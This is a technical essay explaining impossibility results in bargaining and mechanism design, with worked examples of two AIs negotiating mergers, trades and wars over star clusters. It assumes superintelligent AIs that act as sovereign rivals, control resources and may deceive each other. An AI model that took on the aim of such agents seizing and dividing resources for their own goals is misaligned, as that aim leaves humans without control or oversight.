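| 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A's lie harms B more than it helps A, and it is wasteful. Both would prefer a division in which A had 0.65 of each good and B had 0.35. If both exaggerate their attachment to what they own, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. (A could get the same 0.8 and 0.5 by really changing its values instead of lying about them.)

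In this example, A can profit from its lie without knowing anything about B. A keeps the fraction of x that it claims as its weight and receives whatever part of y B gives up, so a larger claim is better for A whatever B reports. The same is true for B. If both AIs reasoned this way, they would push their claims towards 1 and trade almost nothing.

### Dictatorship returns

In this example, the right to refuse is worthless because neither AI can do anything with one good alone, so each has a fallback of √(1 × 0) = 0. A rule that gives A everything leaves B with 0, which is no worse than its fallback, so this dictatorship is technically voluntary as well as efficient and strategy-proof. But if each AI starts with 0.9 of one good and 0.1 of the other, its fallback is worth 0.3, and B would refuse.

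Later economists found that dictatorship is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule for two parties who exchange goods, whether or not they can refuse. Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, recounts that Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved a version in 1979, but it relied on preferences that jump as quantities change. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved it for continuous preferences in which more is better and a mixture is better than an extreme. Hurwicz's theorem then follows, because a party with a fallback of any value would refuse a rule that makes the other party dictator.

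Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, proved that the result still holds if everyone knows that both parties' utilities are linear, meaning that each unit of a good always adds the same amount of utility. The three star clusters in the earlier example fit this description if the AIs can divide them or, if the clusters are indivisible, draw lots for them. A values X at 70 points, so half of X, or a half chance of getting all of it, is worth 35 to A. Schummer's theorem therefore covers that example, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem did not.

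Knowing a lot about each other doesn't help the AIs much either. In the market example, suppose each AI knew that the other's weight was between 0.49 and 0.51. *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb–Douglas preferences* (Momi, 2013) proves that dictatorship is still the only efficient and strategy-proof rule, however narrow the range. (Economists call the utility functions in that example "Cobb–Douglas".) *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Exchange on a Finite Set of Cobb-Douglas Utility Functions* gives a set of just three such functions for which no efficient, strategy-proof rule treats the two parties symmetrically.

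Payments don't help if they are made in one of the goods being divided. *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) studies parties who get a constant return from the good used for payment and diminishing returns from all the others. With two parties, dictatorship is again the only rule that is both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. The reason is related to the problem with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which keep both AIs honest but don't sum to zero. If the AIs want what the payments are made in, destroying the surplus is wasteful.

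*Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* reports examples with four or more parties in which a strategy-proof and efficient rule neither has a dictator nor always leaves the same party with nothing. But Serizawa extended Hurwicz's theorem to any number of parties and goods, so none of these rules can also guarantee every party an outcome at least as good as its fallback.

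### Two exceptions

The impossibility does not hold when the parties need goods in fixed proportions, such as one unit of metal for every two of energy. Goswami and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Antonio Nicolò that trading at a fixed price is strategy-proof and efficient in that case. An AI that built only one kind of machine might have such preferences, but an AI that could substitute a little energy for metal would not.

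Ju describes another exception, which is closer to the original value handshake. Two risk-averse parties don't know which of several things will happen, but they agree on the odds and know that the total to be divided will be the same in every case. Dividing it equally in every case is then efficient, however much either party dislikes risk. Neither party can gain by lying, because the rule doesn't depend on what they report.

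This reasoning also works for unequal shares, so it applies to a war in which one AI is more likely to win. Suppose A and B both want a uniform pile of matter, which each values with diminishing returns, and agree that in a war A would have a 60% chance of taking all of it and B a 40% chance. A would rather have 60% of the pile for certain than take that gamble, and B would rather have 40% for certain. A 60-40 split is therefore efficient, voluntary and strategy-proof, but only because the terms don't depend on anything the AIs keep private. The exception no longer applies if they have private information about the odds, or if there are two kinds of matter and each AI privately values them differently.

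### What remains if honesty comes first

If two AIs insist on honesty and the right to refuse, they have to accept some waste, and Cho shows that no limit on the waste holds in every case. He measures waste as the distance from a division to the nearest efficient one, as a percentage of the greatest distance possible with the available goods. Among parties with linear utilities, no voluntary and strategy-proof mechanism keeps the waste to even 99% or less in every case. Relaxing strategy-proofness in a similar way, by limiting what a liar could obtain, doesn't help.

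This result is less serious than it sounds, because Cho measures distance in quantities of goods, not in utility. Two AIs that value x and y in nearly the same ratio could be far from an efficient division and lose very little utility. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a mechanism that does badly for a few combinations of values might do well for most.

Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, worked out which mechanisms remain. These let the parties trade only in proportions fixed in advance, and the number of parties limits how many proportions are available. Schummer notes that the result assumes the mechanism treats everyone alike and that nobody can change another's share without changing their own. In a simple version, two AIs would swap x for y one for one. Each states how much it wants to swap, and they swap the smaller amount.

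If both AIs report their true utilities of √(xy), each asks to swap 0.5 and the result is efficient. If A pretends to have a weight of 0.8 on x, it asks to swap only 0.2, and its utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A can no longer gain from the lie because its report affects only the amount of trade, not the price. Either AI can also refuse by asking to swap nothing.

The waste appears when the fixed price is wrong. If A's true weight on x is 0.8, it honestly asks to swap 0.2, and B has to accept. After that swap, B would give up to four units of y for another unit of x, and A would accept anything above one. They could both gain if A gave up another 0.1 of x for 0.2 of y, but the rule forbids it. If they could renegotiate the price, A would have a reason to hold out for a better one from the start, and honesty would no longer always be its best strategy.

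The AIs also have to choose the price. It can't depend on their reports, so they would have to base it on something both already know, such as how common each resource is. A would want a high price for x and B a low one. If they bargain over the price using private information, the bargaining brings back the lying that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Why large markets are different

Real markets seem to work despite Hurwicz's theorem. The usual explanation is that a buyer among thousands can hardly affect the price, so she gains almost nothing by lying about what she wants. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved that the most any one trader can gain by manipulating the price falls to zero as the number of traders grows, provided the market grows by adding copies of the existing traders. The same holds if the market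 approaches a limit at which small changes in the economy don't make equilibrium prices jump.

The market example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are n AIs like A, each with one unit of x, and n like B, each with one unit of y, and that all are honest except one owner of x. The table shows that AI's best lie.

| AIs on each side | Best weight to claim on x | Utility from the lie | Gain over honesty |
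|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 1 | 0.707 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.5006 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 0.500006 | 0.001% |

With ten AIs on each side, the claim of 0.8 that worked well against a single rival would reduce the liar's utility to 0.41, because the price would barely move and the liar would end up with too little y.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, obtained a similar result for traders who all misreport at once. With m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which a trader misreports shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the resulting waste shrinks at least as fast as 1/m². With ten times as many traders, the upper bound on misreporting falls to a tenth and the upper bound on waste to a hundredth.

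These results are consistent with Jackson and Barbera's finding that strategy-proof rules remain inefficient however large the economy becomes. Strategy-proof rules must eliminate any gain from lying. Allowing the small gain that remains in a large market makes it possible to avoid almost all the inefficiency.

Two rivals get no such benefit, because each is the only seller of what it owns and the only buyer of what the other owns. If an AI ran a thousand copies of itself, the market would still not be competitive, because copies with the same goal have no reason to undercut each other and would all tell the same lie. A large number of AIs with similar resources and different goals would help, because neither A nor B could then hold out for a better price without losing the trade to someone else.

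## What does the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rule out, and how much is lost?

Hurwicz's theorem requires honesty to be best whatever the other party does. If honesty only has to be best on average, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments make efficient deals possible without a subsidy. But a party that already knows its own type may expect to do worse than it would without a deal, and so refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this problem is unavoidable when two parties bargain over a single item without an outside subsidy.

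### The theorem

Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, as in the earlier example. The piano is worth s to her and b to him. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Erika knows s, Peter knows b, and neither value gives any clue about the other.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, with a positive probability density throughout, and both people know these probabilities. The two ranges overlap.
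- Both value money at a constant rate and neither minds risk. If they trade at a price p, Erika gains p − s and Peter gains b − p.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value, so each must expect to do at least as well as they would without a trade.
- Erika receives exactly what Peter pays.

Under these assumptions, no Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism is ex post efficient. Efficiency here means that Peter gets the piano whenever b is greater than s, and Erika keeps it whenever s is greater.

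The theorem applies only if the ranges overlap, because otherwise it is already clear whether Erika and Peter should trade. If Erika's value were between 0 and 0.4 and Peter's between 0.6 and 1, they should always trade, and a price of 0.5 would suit them both.

### The proof

The proof works out how much Erika and Peter must earn before honesty pays, and compares this with what their trade creates.

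Let P(s) be the probability that Erika sells when her value is s, and let U(s) be the gain she expects. Suppose she claims a slightly higher value, s + d. She then gets the same payments and the same chance of a sale as an Erika whose value really is s + d, but losing the piano costs her d less. Honesty is therefore best only if

U(s) ≥ U(s + d) + d·P(s + d).

If Erika had the higher value, she could also claim the lower one, so U(s + d) ≥ U(s) − d·P(s). Together, these inequalities imply that her expected gain falls as her value rises, at the rate P(s) for very small d. Her expected gain at s is therefore the gain she would expect at her highest possible value, plus the integral of P(t) from s up to that value. Economists call this second part an *informational rent*. The mechanism has to leave her this rent so that she has no reason to overstate her value.

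The same reasoning applies in reverse to Peter, whose expected gain rises with b at a rate equal to his probability of buying. Otherwise, he would pose as a less eager buyer.

Now suppose that they trade whenever Peter's value is higher than Erika's. Let F₁(t) be the probability that Erika's value is below t, and F₂(t) the probability that Peter's is. If Erika's value is t, she sells with probability P(t) = 1 − F₂(t). She gets this slice of the rent whenever her value is below t, so it is worth F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) on average. If Peter's value is t, he buys with probability F₁(t). He gets this slice whenever his value is above t, which has probability 1 − F₂(t), so his average slice is the same size as hers.

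The gain from trade divides into the same slices. When the buyer and seller trade, they gain b − s, the distance between their values. A number t lies between s and b with probability F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)), and integrating this over all t gives the expected gain, G.

If both values have the same range, Erika and Peter each receive a rent of G on average, but their trade creates only G in total. An entry fee could cover the shortfall, but Erika receives no rent if her value is the highest possible, and Peter receives none if his is the lowest. In that case, at least one of them would refuse to pay.

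If the ranges are different, Erika's rent contains only the slices in her range and Peter's only those in his. The slices that lie in both ranges are the ones that the mechanism must pay for twice. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is therefore

∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

where t runs from Peter's lowest possible value to Erika's highest. This is positive whenever the ranges overlap, which proves the theorem.

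A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism needs exactly this subsidy if, when they trade, Peter pays the higher of Erika's reported value and his own lowest possible value, and Erika receives the lower of Peter's reported value and her own highest possible value. With the subsidy, honesty is best for both, whatever the other reports. Without it, no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can make honesty best for both, even on average over the other's possible values.

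### When all values are equally likely

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider an example in which s and b are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then F₁(t) = t and 1 − F₂(t) = 1 − t, so the subsidy is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The expected gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute an amount equal to the entire gain.

Without an outsider, they have to give up some trades, and the budget determines how many. If the mechanism lets Peter buy when his value is b, it can charge him b, but he can then pay less when his value is higher by pretending it is b. The chance that his value is higher is 1 − b, so the sale adds only b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1, to what the mechanism can collect. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, point out that this is the marginal revenue of an ordinary monopolist, who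 must cut the price for existing customers to win one more. By the same reasoning, buying from Erika when her value is s costs 2s.

The budget balances only if 2b − 1 is at least 2s on average over the trades that go ahead, so b must exceed s by at least 1/2 on average. If the buyer and seller traded whenever b was greater than s, b would exceed s by only 1/3 on average.

The trades with the smallest differences lower the average and create the least value, so the best mechanism excludes them. If it allows only trades in which b exceeds s by at least d, the average difference is (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4. Peter and Erika therefore trade only if he values the piano at least 1/4 more than she does. They miss the least valuable 44% of the trades that would have benefited them, and their expected gain is 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6.

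### Splitting the difference

A simple game from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) achieves this. The buyer, Peter, and the seller, Erika, each submit a sealed offer. If Peter offers more than Erika asks, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise she keeps the piano.

Neither Erika nor Peter bids honestly in this game. When their values are evenly spread, there is an equilibrium in which Erika asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and Peter offers 2b/3 + 1/12. Peter's offers are then spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If Erika raises her price slightly, she gains half the increase on every trade that goes ahead, but loses the trades where Peter's offer only just met her price. The two effects cancel when her price exceeds her value by half the distance from her price to 3/4, and solving for the price gives her equilibrium strategy. Peter's strategy follows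 in the same way.

Peter's offer is higher than Erika's price exactly when b exceeds s by more than 1/4. The game therefore achieves the highest expected gain possible in any voluntary bargaining procedure without a subsidy. The revelation principle turns the game into a mechanism in which Erika and Peter honestly report s and b. If b exceeds s by at least 1/4, they trade at a price of (s + b + 0.5)/3.

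Suppose the piano is worth 0.4 to Erika and 0.6 to Peter. She asks for 0.517, he offers 0.483, and there is no sale. If they see each other's offers, each can work out the other's value and realise that they have missed a gain of 0.2. They would then want to bargain again. But if they had expected a second round, they would have made different offers in the first, and the theorem applies to the whole sequence. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) cites a result by Ausubel and Deneckere that parties who bargain over time can eventually make every efficient trade. They are no better off overall, because value is now lost through delay.

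The game has many equilibria besides the one described above. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two uncountably large families of them, even with evenly spread values. In the worst equilibrium, Erika always asks for 1 and Peter always offers 0. They never trade, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports from eight experiments that people captured a large part of the possible gain and behaved roughly as in the first equilibrium. Two AIs of different design might have less in common to guide them to the same equilibrium, but they could agree in advance to use the equivalent honest mechanism.

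### An exception that does not last

The theorem depends on values that can lie anywhere in a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where each trader has only two possible values. Erika, the seller, values the item at 1 or 4, and Peter, the buyer, values it at 0 or 3, each with probability one-half. The rule "sell at price 2 if both are willing" is then fully efficient, because they should trade only if Erika's value is 1 and Peter's is 3, and both would then accept the price.

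The example works because the possible values are far apart. If Erika's value is 1, her only possible lie is to claim 4, not something slightly above 1. A seller with a value of 4 never sells, so the mechanism doesn't need to pay Erika any rent to tell the truth.

If every value from 1 to 4 is possible for Erika and every value from 0 to 3 for Peter, however unlikely most of them are, then efficiency is impossible again. But the theorem doesn't determine how much is lost, and the loss may be very small. Suppose that each value has a 99% chance of being at one of the two original points and a 1% chance of being spread evenly over the range. A fixed price of 2 then misses a few trades, such as when Erika's value is 1 and Peter's is 1.5, but it loses only about 0.3% of the possible gain.

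### Fixed prices

A fixed price gives neither party a reason to lie, as when the AIs swapped goods, because each accepts the price if it is profitable. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 leads to a trade when s is below 1/2 and b is above it. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average gain per trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum.

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that fixed prices are essentially the only strategy-proof mechanisms. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* explains why in a few lines.

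When they trade, the price Peter pays can't depend on his own report, because he would choose whichever report made it lowest. The price Erika receives can't depend on hers, because she would choose whichever report made it highest. Since he pays exactly what she receives, neither report can affect the price.

The price can still be random. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, prove Hagerty and Rogerson's result without some technical conditions that the original proof needed. Every mechanism that is strategy-proof, budget-balanced and voluntary ex post gives the same payoffs as a price drawn from a lottery that the parties can't influence. In one of their examples, Erika and Peter report their values, trade with probability b − s, and use the average of the two reports as the price. If Erika exaggerates her value, she gets a better price but loses more in missed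 sales. They would do equally well by drawing a price at random between 0 and 1 and trading if both accept it, because b − s is the probability that the price falls between their values, and the average of s and b is the average of the prices that do. Either method captures only half of the possible gain when values are evenly spread.

McAfee showed that if Peter's median value is higher than Erika's, any fixed price between the two medians yields, on average, at least half of the possible gain. The gain can be divided into Peter's part, b − p, and Erika's part, p − s. When b is above p, they obtain Peter's part if Erika accepts the price, which has a probability of at least one-half. When s is below p, they obtain Erika's part if Peter accepts, which also has a probability of at least one-half. The gain from efficient trade can't exceed the sum of the two parts, so the fixed price yields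 at least half of it.

Without this condition, even the best fixed price may capture almost none of the gain from trade. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) attributes the general result to Blumrosen and Dobzinski. As an invented example, suppose that for every t between 0 and 20, Erika's value is below t with probability e^(t−20) and Peter's is above t with probability e^(−t). Erika's value is then usually near 20 and Peter's is usually near 0. On the rare occasions when Peter's value is higher and they should trade, the right price could be almost anywhere between 0 and 20, so any single price captures less than 10% of the possible gain. A wider range would reduce that share further.

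*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies strategy-proof mechanisms that charge the buyer more than they pay the seller and destroy the difference. Because the parties no longer have to face the same price, a mechanism that also uses lotteries can let them trade in several separate ranges of value. In some cases both parties do far better than under any fixed price, even after subtracting the money destroyed. But these mechanisms can't guarantee any constant share of the possible gain either. If honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, destroying money never helps.

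### The worst case

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism in which honesty is best on average always captures at least half of the possible gain, as long as the two values are independent. This bound can't be raised, because in some cases the best such mechanism captures barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case was between 31.7% and 73.6%.

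In the worst cases that Liu and colleagues construct, Erika's value is nearly always close to the top of the range and Peter's close to the bottom. The best mechanism lets them trade only if Erika has the lowest possible value or Peter has the highest. These cases are quite special, since in a very similar family of distributions the best mechanism captures almost the whole gain.

*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to markets with many buyers and sellers, and *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends it to a general class of markets in which values have several dimensions.

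The best mechanism can be complicated and depends on the exact probabilities, so researchers have studied a simpler one, in which a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With evenly spread values, this mechanism captures 75% of the possible gain, the same as a fixed price of 1/2. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that it always captures at least 1/e, or about 37%. In the worst known cases it captures less than half, but the exact minimum share is unknown.

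All these percentages measure the gain from trade, which leaves out the value Erika gets from keeping her piano. *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) includes that value and finds that the best mechanism always achieves at least 88.8% of the maximum total value, and the best fixed price at least 73.8%.

The choice of measure matters most when trade is rarely worthwhile. In the example with values between 0 and 20, a fixed price loses more than 90% of the possible gain from trade. But Peter values the piano more than Erika does in only about one in 23 million cases. Erika almost always keeps a piano worth about 19 to her, so the loss is a negligible part of the total value.

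The following table applies both measures to the case of evenly spread values between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Kind of honesty | Expected gain | Share of possible gain | Share of maximum total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever b is greater than s, with a subsidy of 1/6 | Strategy-proof | 0.167 | 100% | 100% |
| Trade if b exceeds s by at least 1/4 | Best on average | 0.141 | 84% | 96% |
| Coin toss decides who makes the only offer | Best on average, in its equivalent honest form | 0.125 | 75% | 94% |
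| Fixed price of 1/2 | Strategy-proof | 0.125 | 75% | 94% |
| Price drawn at random between 0 and 1 | Strategy-proof | 0.083 | 50% | 88% |
| Never trade | Nothing to report | 0 | 0% | 75% |

### Trading control of a resource

To apply the theorem to a merger, suppose A controls a star cluster that B could also use. If they don't merge, A keeps the cluster. If they do, the successor can devote the cluster to B's goal and compensate A with energy from elsewhere, which both AIs value at the same constant rate. The cluster replaces the piano, and the energy replaces money.

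If each AI's value for the cluster is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units of energy, the best mechanism transfers it only when B values it at least 25 units more than A does. If A values it at 40 and B at 60, the successor would keep using the cluster for A's goal, although both AIs would prefer to transfer it for 50 units. On average, the AIs together gain 14.1 units from the mechanism, compared with 16.7 if they knew each other's values.

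A third party could make up the difference by contributing 16.7 units on average. It might do so if it would lose more than that from a war between A and B. A third party could also exploit the AIs. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a broker who controls all trade between the two sides and seeks to maximise its own profit. With these values, the broker would transfer the cluster only if B valued it at least 50 units more than A did. On average, the AIs would together gain 4.2 units and the broker would take another 4.2.

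Energy is a convenient form of payment only if B has enough of it, and the price in the split-the-difference game can be as high as 75 units. The more of the universe the AIs are contesting, the less energy either has left to pay with.

They could instead transfer part of their chance of controlling the successor. An AI that maximises expected utility values a 2% chance of control twice as much as a 1% chance, so it satisfies the assumption about risk even if it has diminishing returns to energy or matter. The earlier problem, in which two AIs choose between a compromise and a coin flip for total control, is a trade of this kind. If they accept the compromise, A loses 0.5 − x and B gains y − 0.5. The best mechanism in that problem selected the compromise only if x + y was above 1.25, so it also required B's gain to exceed A's loss by a margin of 1/4, and it also captured 84% of the possible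 gain.

The analogy is weaker when the AIs' private information is about how well they would fight rather than what they want. The theorem assumes that each party knows what it would get without a deal. This holds in the piano example, because Erika's value for the piano has no effect on what Peter gets if they don't trade. But if A has a secret weapon, B's prospects in a war are worse than B believes.

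The AIs also have to agree on how likely each value is, and a mechanism designed for the wrong probabilities may do much worse than 84%. A fixed price is safer in this respect. To use McAfee's guarantee, they only need to find a price that A and B would each accept at least half the time. They would give up some of the possible gain, but the rule would still keep both of them honest if their estimates were wrong.

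Finally, Erika owns the whole piano, whereas two AIs on the brink of war may each have some chance of ending up with the cluster. This difference can help them, because efficient trade is sometimes possible when both parties start with a share.

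## When do the fallback and the size of the gains make an efficient merger possible?

In the piano example, efficient trade needs a subsidy of 1/6 because Erika and Peter lose nothing by refusing to take part. If refusing cost each of them 1/12, perhaps because a court would fine them, each would pay an entry fee of up to 1/12, whatever the piano was worth to them. The two fees would then replace the subsidy. So the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility depends on what each party gets without a deal.

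Two AIs that would otherwise go to war have a lot to lose by refusing to merge, so they may be able to merge efficiently where a buyer and a seller could not trade efficiently. Whether they can depends on how much the war would destroy, how it would divide the rest, and what each AI knows that the other doesn't.

### Private strength

Suppose two AIs contest a prize worth 1 to each, which they can divide in any proportion. Each AI is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. A strong AI beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and AIs of equal strength each win half the time. A strong AI therefore expects to win with probability 0.65, and a weak one with probability 0.35.

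If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, a strong AI expects 0.45 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.15. Both types prefer an equal split. Since the split doesn't depend on what the AIs report, neither can gain by lying.

If war costs each side only 0.1, a strong AI expects 0.55 from fighting and refuses an equal split. Offering strong AIs a larger share doesn't help, because in a deal that never leads to war, an AI's share depends on what it says and not on its true strength. A weak AI can therefore get a strong AI's share by claiming to be strong. Such a deal would have to give every type of each AI an expected share of at least 0.55, but the two AIs' shares of a prize worth 1 average only 0.5, so no deal can avoid war in every case.

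Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, war destroys a fraction of the prize. Each side's strongest type has an expected chance of winning, and a deal that always avoids war exists only if the sum of these two chances, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is at most 1. The sum is 1.3 in the example, so war must destroy at least 23% of the prize for such a deal to exist. If war would destroy more than half of the prize, an equal split avoids war however the AIs' strengths are distributed.

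Fey and Ramsay (2009) showed in *Mechanism design goes to war* that when war instead costs each side a fixed amount, the two costs must add up to at least the amount by which that sum exceeds 1. In the example, they must total at least 0.30, which could be 0.15 for each side or unequal amounts. If war cost A 0.05 and B 0.25, a strong A would demand 0.60 and a strong B 0.40, so a 60-40 split would satisfy both.

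Here, both AIs know that some peaceful division would be better for them than war, whereas Erika and Peter in the piano example can't be sure that a sale would benefit them both. This impossibility also holds with only two types on each side, while the piano theorem needs values that can lie anywhere in a range. Peace fails because two strong AIs each expect to win 65% of the time, which adds up to 130%, even though neither has made a mistake given what it knows.

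Peace is harder to guarantee when rivals are likely to be weak, because a strong AI is then more confident of winning. If each AI were weak with probability 0.9, a strong one would expect to win 77% of the time, and peace would be certain only if war destroyed at least 35% of the prize. If each were weak with probability 0.1, destroying 6% would be enough. Bester and Wärneryd connect this finding to the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that those who want peace should prepare for war. They also find that better information about a rival's strength makes peace easier if extra strength brings diminishing returns.

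A deal that always avoids war gives the AIs the same expected payoffs as some fixed split. So in a merger like this, an AI would gain nothing from having a secret weapon. The AIs would have to set the terms using only what both already know.

Fey and Ramsay allow each side to go to war even after it has seen the proposed terms, which might contain clues about its rival's strength. This doesn't change the condition for peace, because neither side learns anything from a fixed split. They also consider a mediator who can punish both sides by taking away part of the prize, and find that this never makes peace possible where it was impossible before. A subsidy does make peace possible in such cases. When war costs each AI 0.1, an outsider would have to add 0.1 to the prize.

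### When war is too cheap

The AIs can still avoid most wars when they can't avoid them all. If war costs each side 0.1, the deal with the lowest chance of war works as follows:

- Two weak AIs split the prize equally.
- A strong AI gets 0.7 and a weak one 0.3.
- Two strong AIs fight.

A strong AI then expects 0.55, the same as from refusing the deal. An honest weak AI expects 0.40. If it claimed to be strong, it would get 0.7 from a weak rival but would have to fight a strong one, expecting only 0.1. That also averages 0.40, so it has no reason to lie. War breaks out in a quarter of cases. If the AIs could only accept or refuse an equal split, strong AIs would always refuse, and war would break out in three-quarters of cases.

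The deal's drawback is that the AIs must commit in advance to a war if both report that they are strong, even though neither will want it then. Each would get 0.5 from an equal split but expects only 0.4 from the war. But if weak AIs expected the war to be called off, they would claim to be strong, and the deal would fail.

Bester and Wärneryd calculated the lowest possible chance of war for an example with four equally likely levels of strength on each side.

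| Share of the prize that war destroys | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|
| 29% or more | 0% |
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

If strength can take any value in a range, the chance of war approaches 100% as war destroys even less of the prize. But war doesn't always become more likely as a party's rival gets stronger. When war destroys 20% of the prize, a party of the second-lowest strength never fights a rival of the lowest strength under the best deal. It always fights an equal, but it fights a rival one level stronger 59% of the time and a rival of the highest strength 35% of the time.

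These results imply that superintelligent AIs would find it harder to agree on a merger if they could fight efficiently than if war would ruin them both. For example, an AI that could disable its rival in a quick first strike might destroy very little of what they were fighting over.

### Private costs and extra gains

Private information about the costs of war is less harmful. If both AIs know that A would win 60% of the time, a 60-40 split gives each at least as much as it could expect from a war, however little the war would cost it. Fey and Ramsay prove in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that such a peaceful arrangement always exists when the odds are common knowledge, even if each side's costs are private.

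They illustrate the difference with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would bear the costs of a war to defend itself, but they were uncertain about its strength, because they didn't know how well it would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

Besides saving the costs of war, a successor can put each resource to its best use. Suppose that this raises the total value of the prize from 1 to 1.1 and that war costs each side 0.1. Each AI can then get 0.55, which is enough for even a strong AI to accept the merger, so the impossibility disappears. This reasoning goes beyond the models of war described above, but it implies that a gain from combining different goals helps in the same way as a higher cost of war.

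The three star clusters from the first section show how large this effect can be. Giving cluster X to A and clusters Y and Z to B is worth 70 points to A and 90 to B. Winning all three would be worth 100 points to either AI. If each thought it had a 65% chance of doing so, both would accept this division even if war caused no losses. They could agree on it without discussing their strength, but they would have to know which division to propose, and that depends on their values, which are also private.

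### Known odds and private values

Now suppose the AIs know their odds in a war but not how much each values a particular cluster. A then has a claim to the cluster equal to its chance of winning, and B has a claim to the rest. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied the equivalent problem in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987), where business partners own shares in an asset and want to transfer all of it to whoever values it most. Figueroa and Skreta recount in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) that, unlike a buyer and a seller, the partners can do this efficiently if their shares are close enough to equal.

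Let r be a partner's share, and suppose each partner's value v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The following steps show which shares allow an efficient transfer.

1. *Make honesty pay.* Give the asset to the partner who reports the higher value, and pay the other partner an amount equal to that reported value. Each partner then ends up with the full value that the asset creates, so each wants it to go to whoever values it most. Both are honest.

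2. *Work out the bill.* An outsider would have to make these payments, which equal the higher of the two values. On average this is 2/3.

3. *Charge entry fees.* A partner with value v expects the higher of the two values to be (1 + v²)/2. Without a deal, this partner's share is worth rv. The partner will therefore pay a fee of up to (1 + v²)/2 − rv to take part. This limit is lowest when v = r, where it equals (1 − r²)/2. If the fee were any higher, a partner with that value would refuse.

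4. *Compare.* The two fees cover the bill if (1 − r_A²)/2 + (1 − r_B²)/2 is at least 2/3. This simplifies to

r_A² + r_B² ≤ 2/3.

Since the shares add up to 1, each must lie between about 21% and 79%. When they do, the partners don't need an outsider, because they can rearrange the payments to sum to zero every time without changing what either expects. If one partner owns everything, the sum of the squares is 1 and the shortfall is 1/6, which equals the subsidy Erika and Peter needed.

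Divided ownership helps because a partner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. Erika can only sell, so she always has an incentive to overstate her value. A partner with a half share has an incentive to understate a high value, because it will probably buy, and to overstate a low one, because it will probably sell. At a value in the middle, these incentives cancel. Economists call the type least eager to take part the *critical type*. Erika's critical type is the highest possible value, at which she has nothing to gain from a sale, while a half-share partner's is 1/2, at which it still has a good chance of gaining from either buying or selling.

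With equal shares, a simple auction is enough. Each partner makes a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the whole asset and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of its value, so the asset always goes to the partner who values it more.

The theorem is about partnerships, but the same calculation applies to a war with known odds if both AIs value energy at a constant rate and can use it for payments. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, A values a cluster at 40 units of energy, and B values it at 60. A bids about 27 and B bids 40, so B gets the cluster and pays A 20 units. A half chance of the cluster is worth 20 units to A and 30 to B, so even compared with a war that destroyed nothing, A does equally well and B is 10 units better off. The best mechanism failed to transfer the cluster at these values when A owned it outright.

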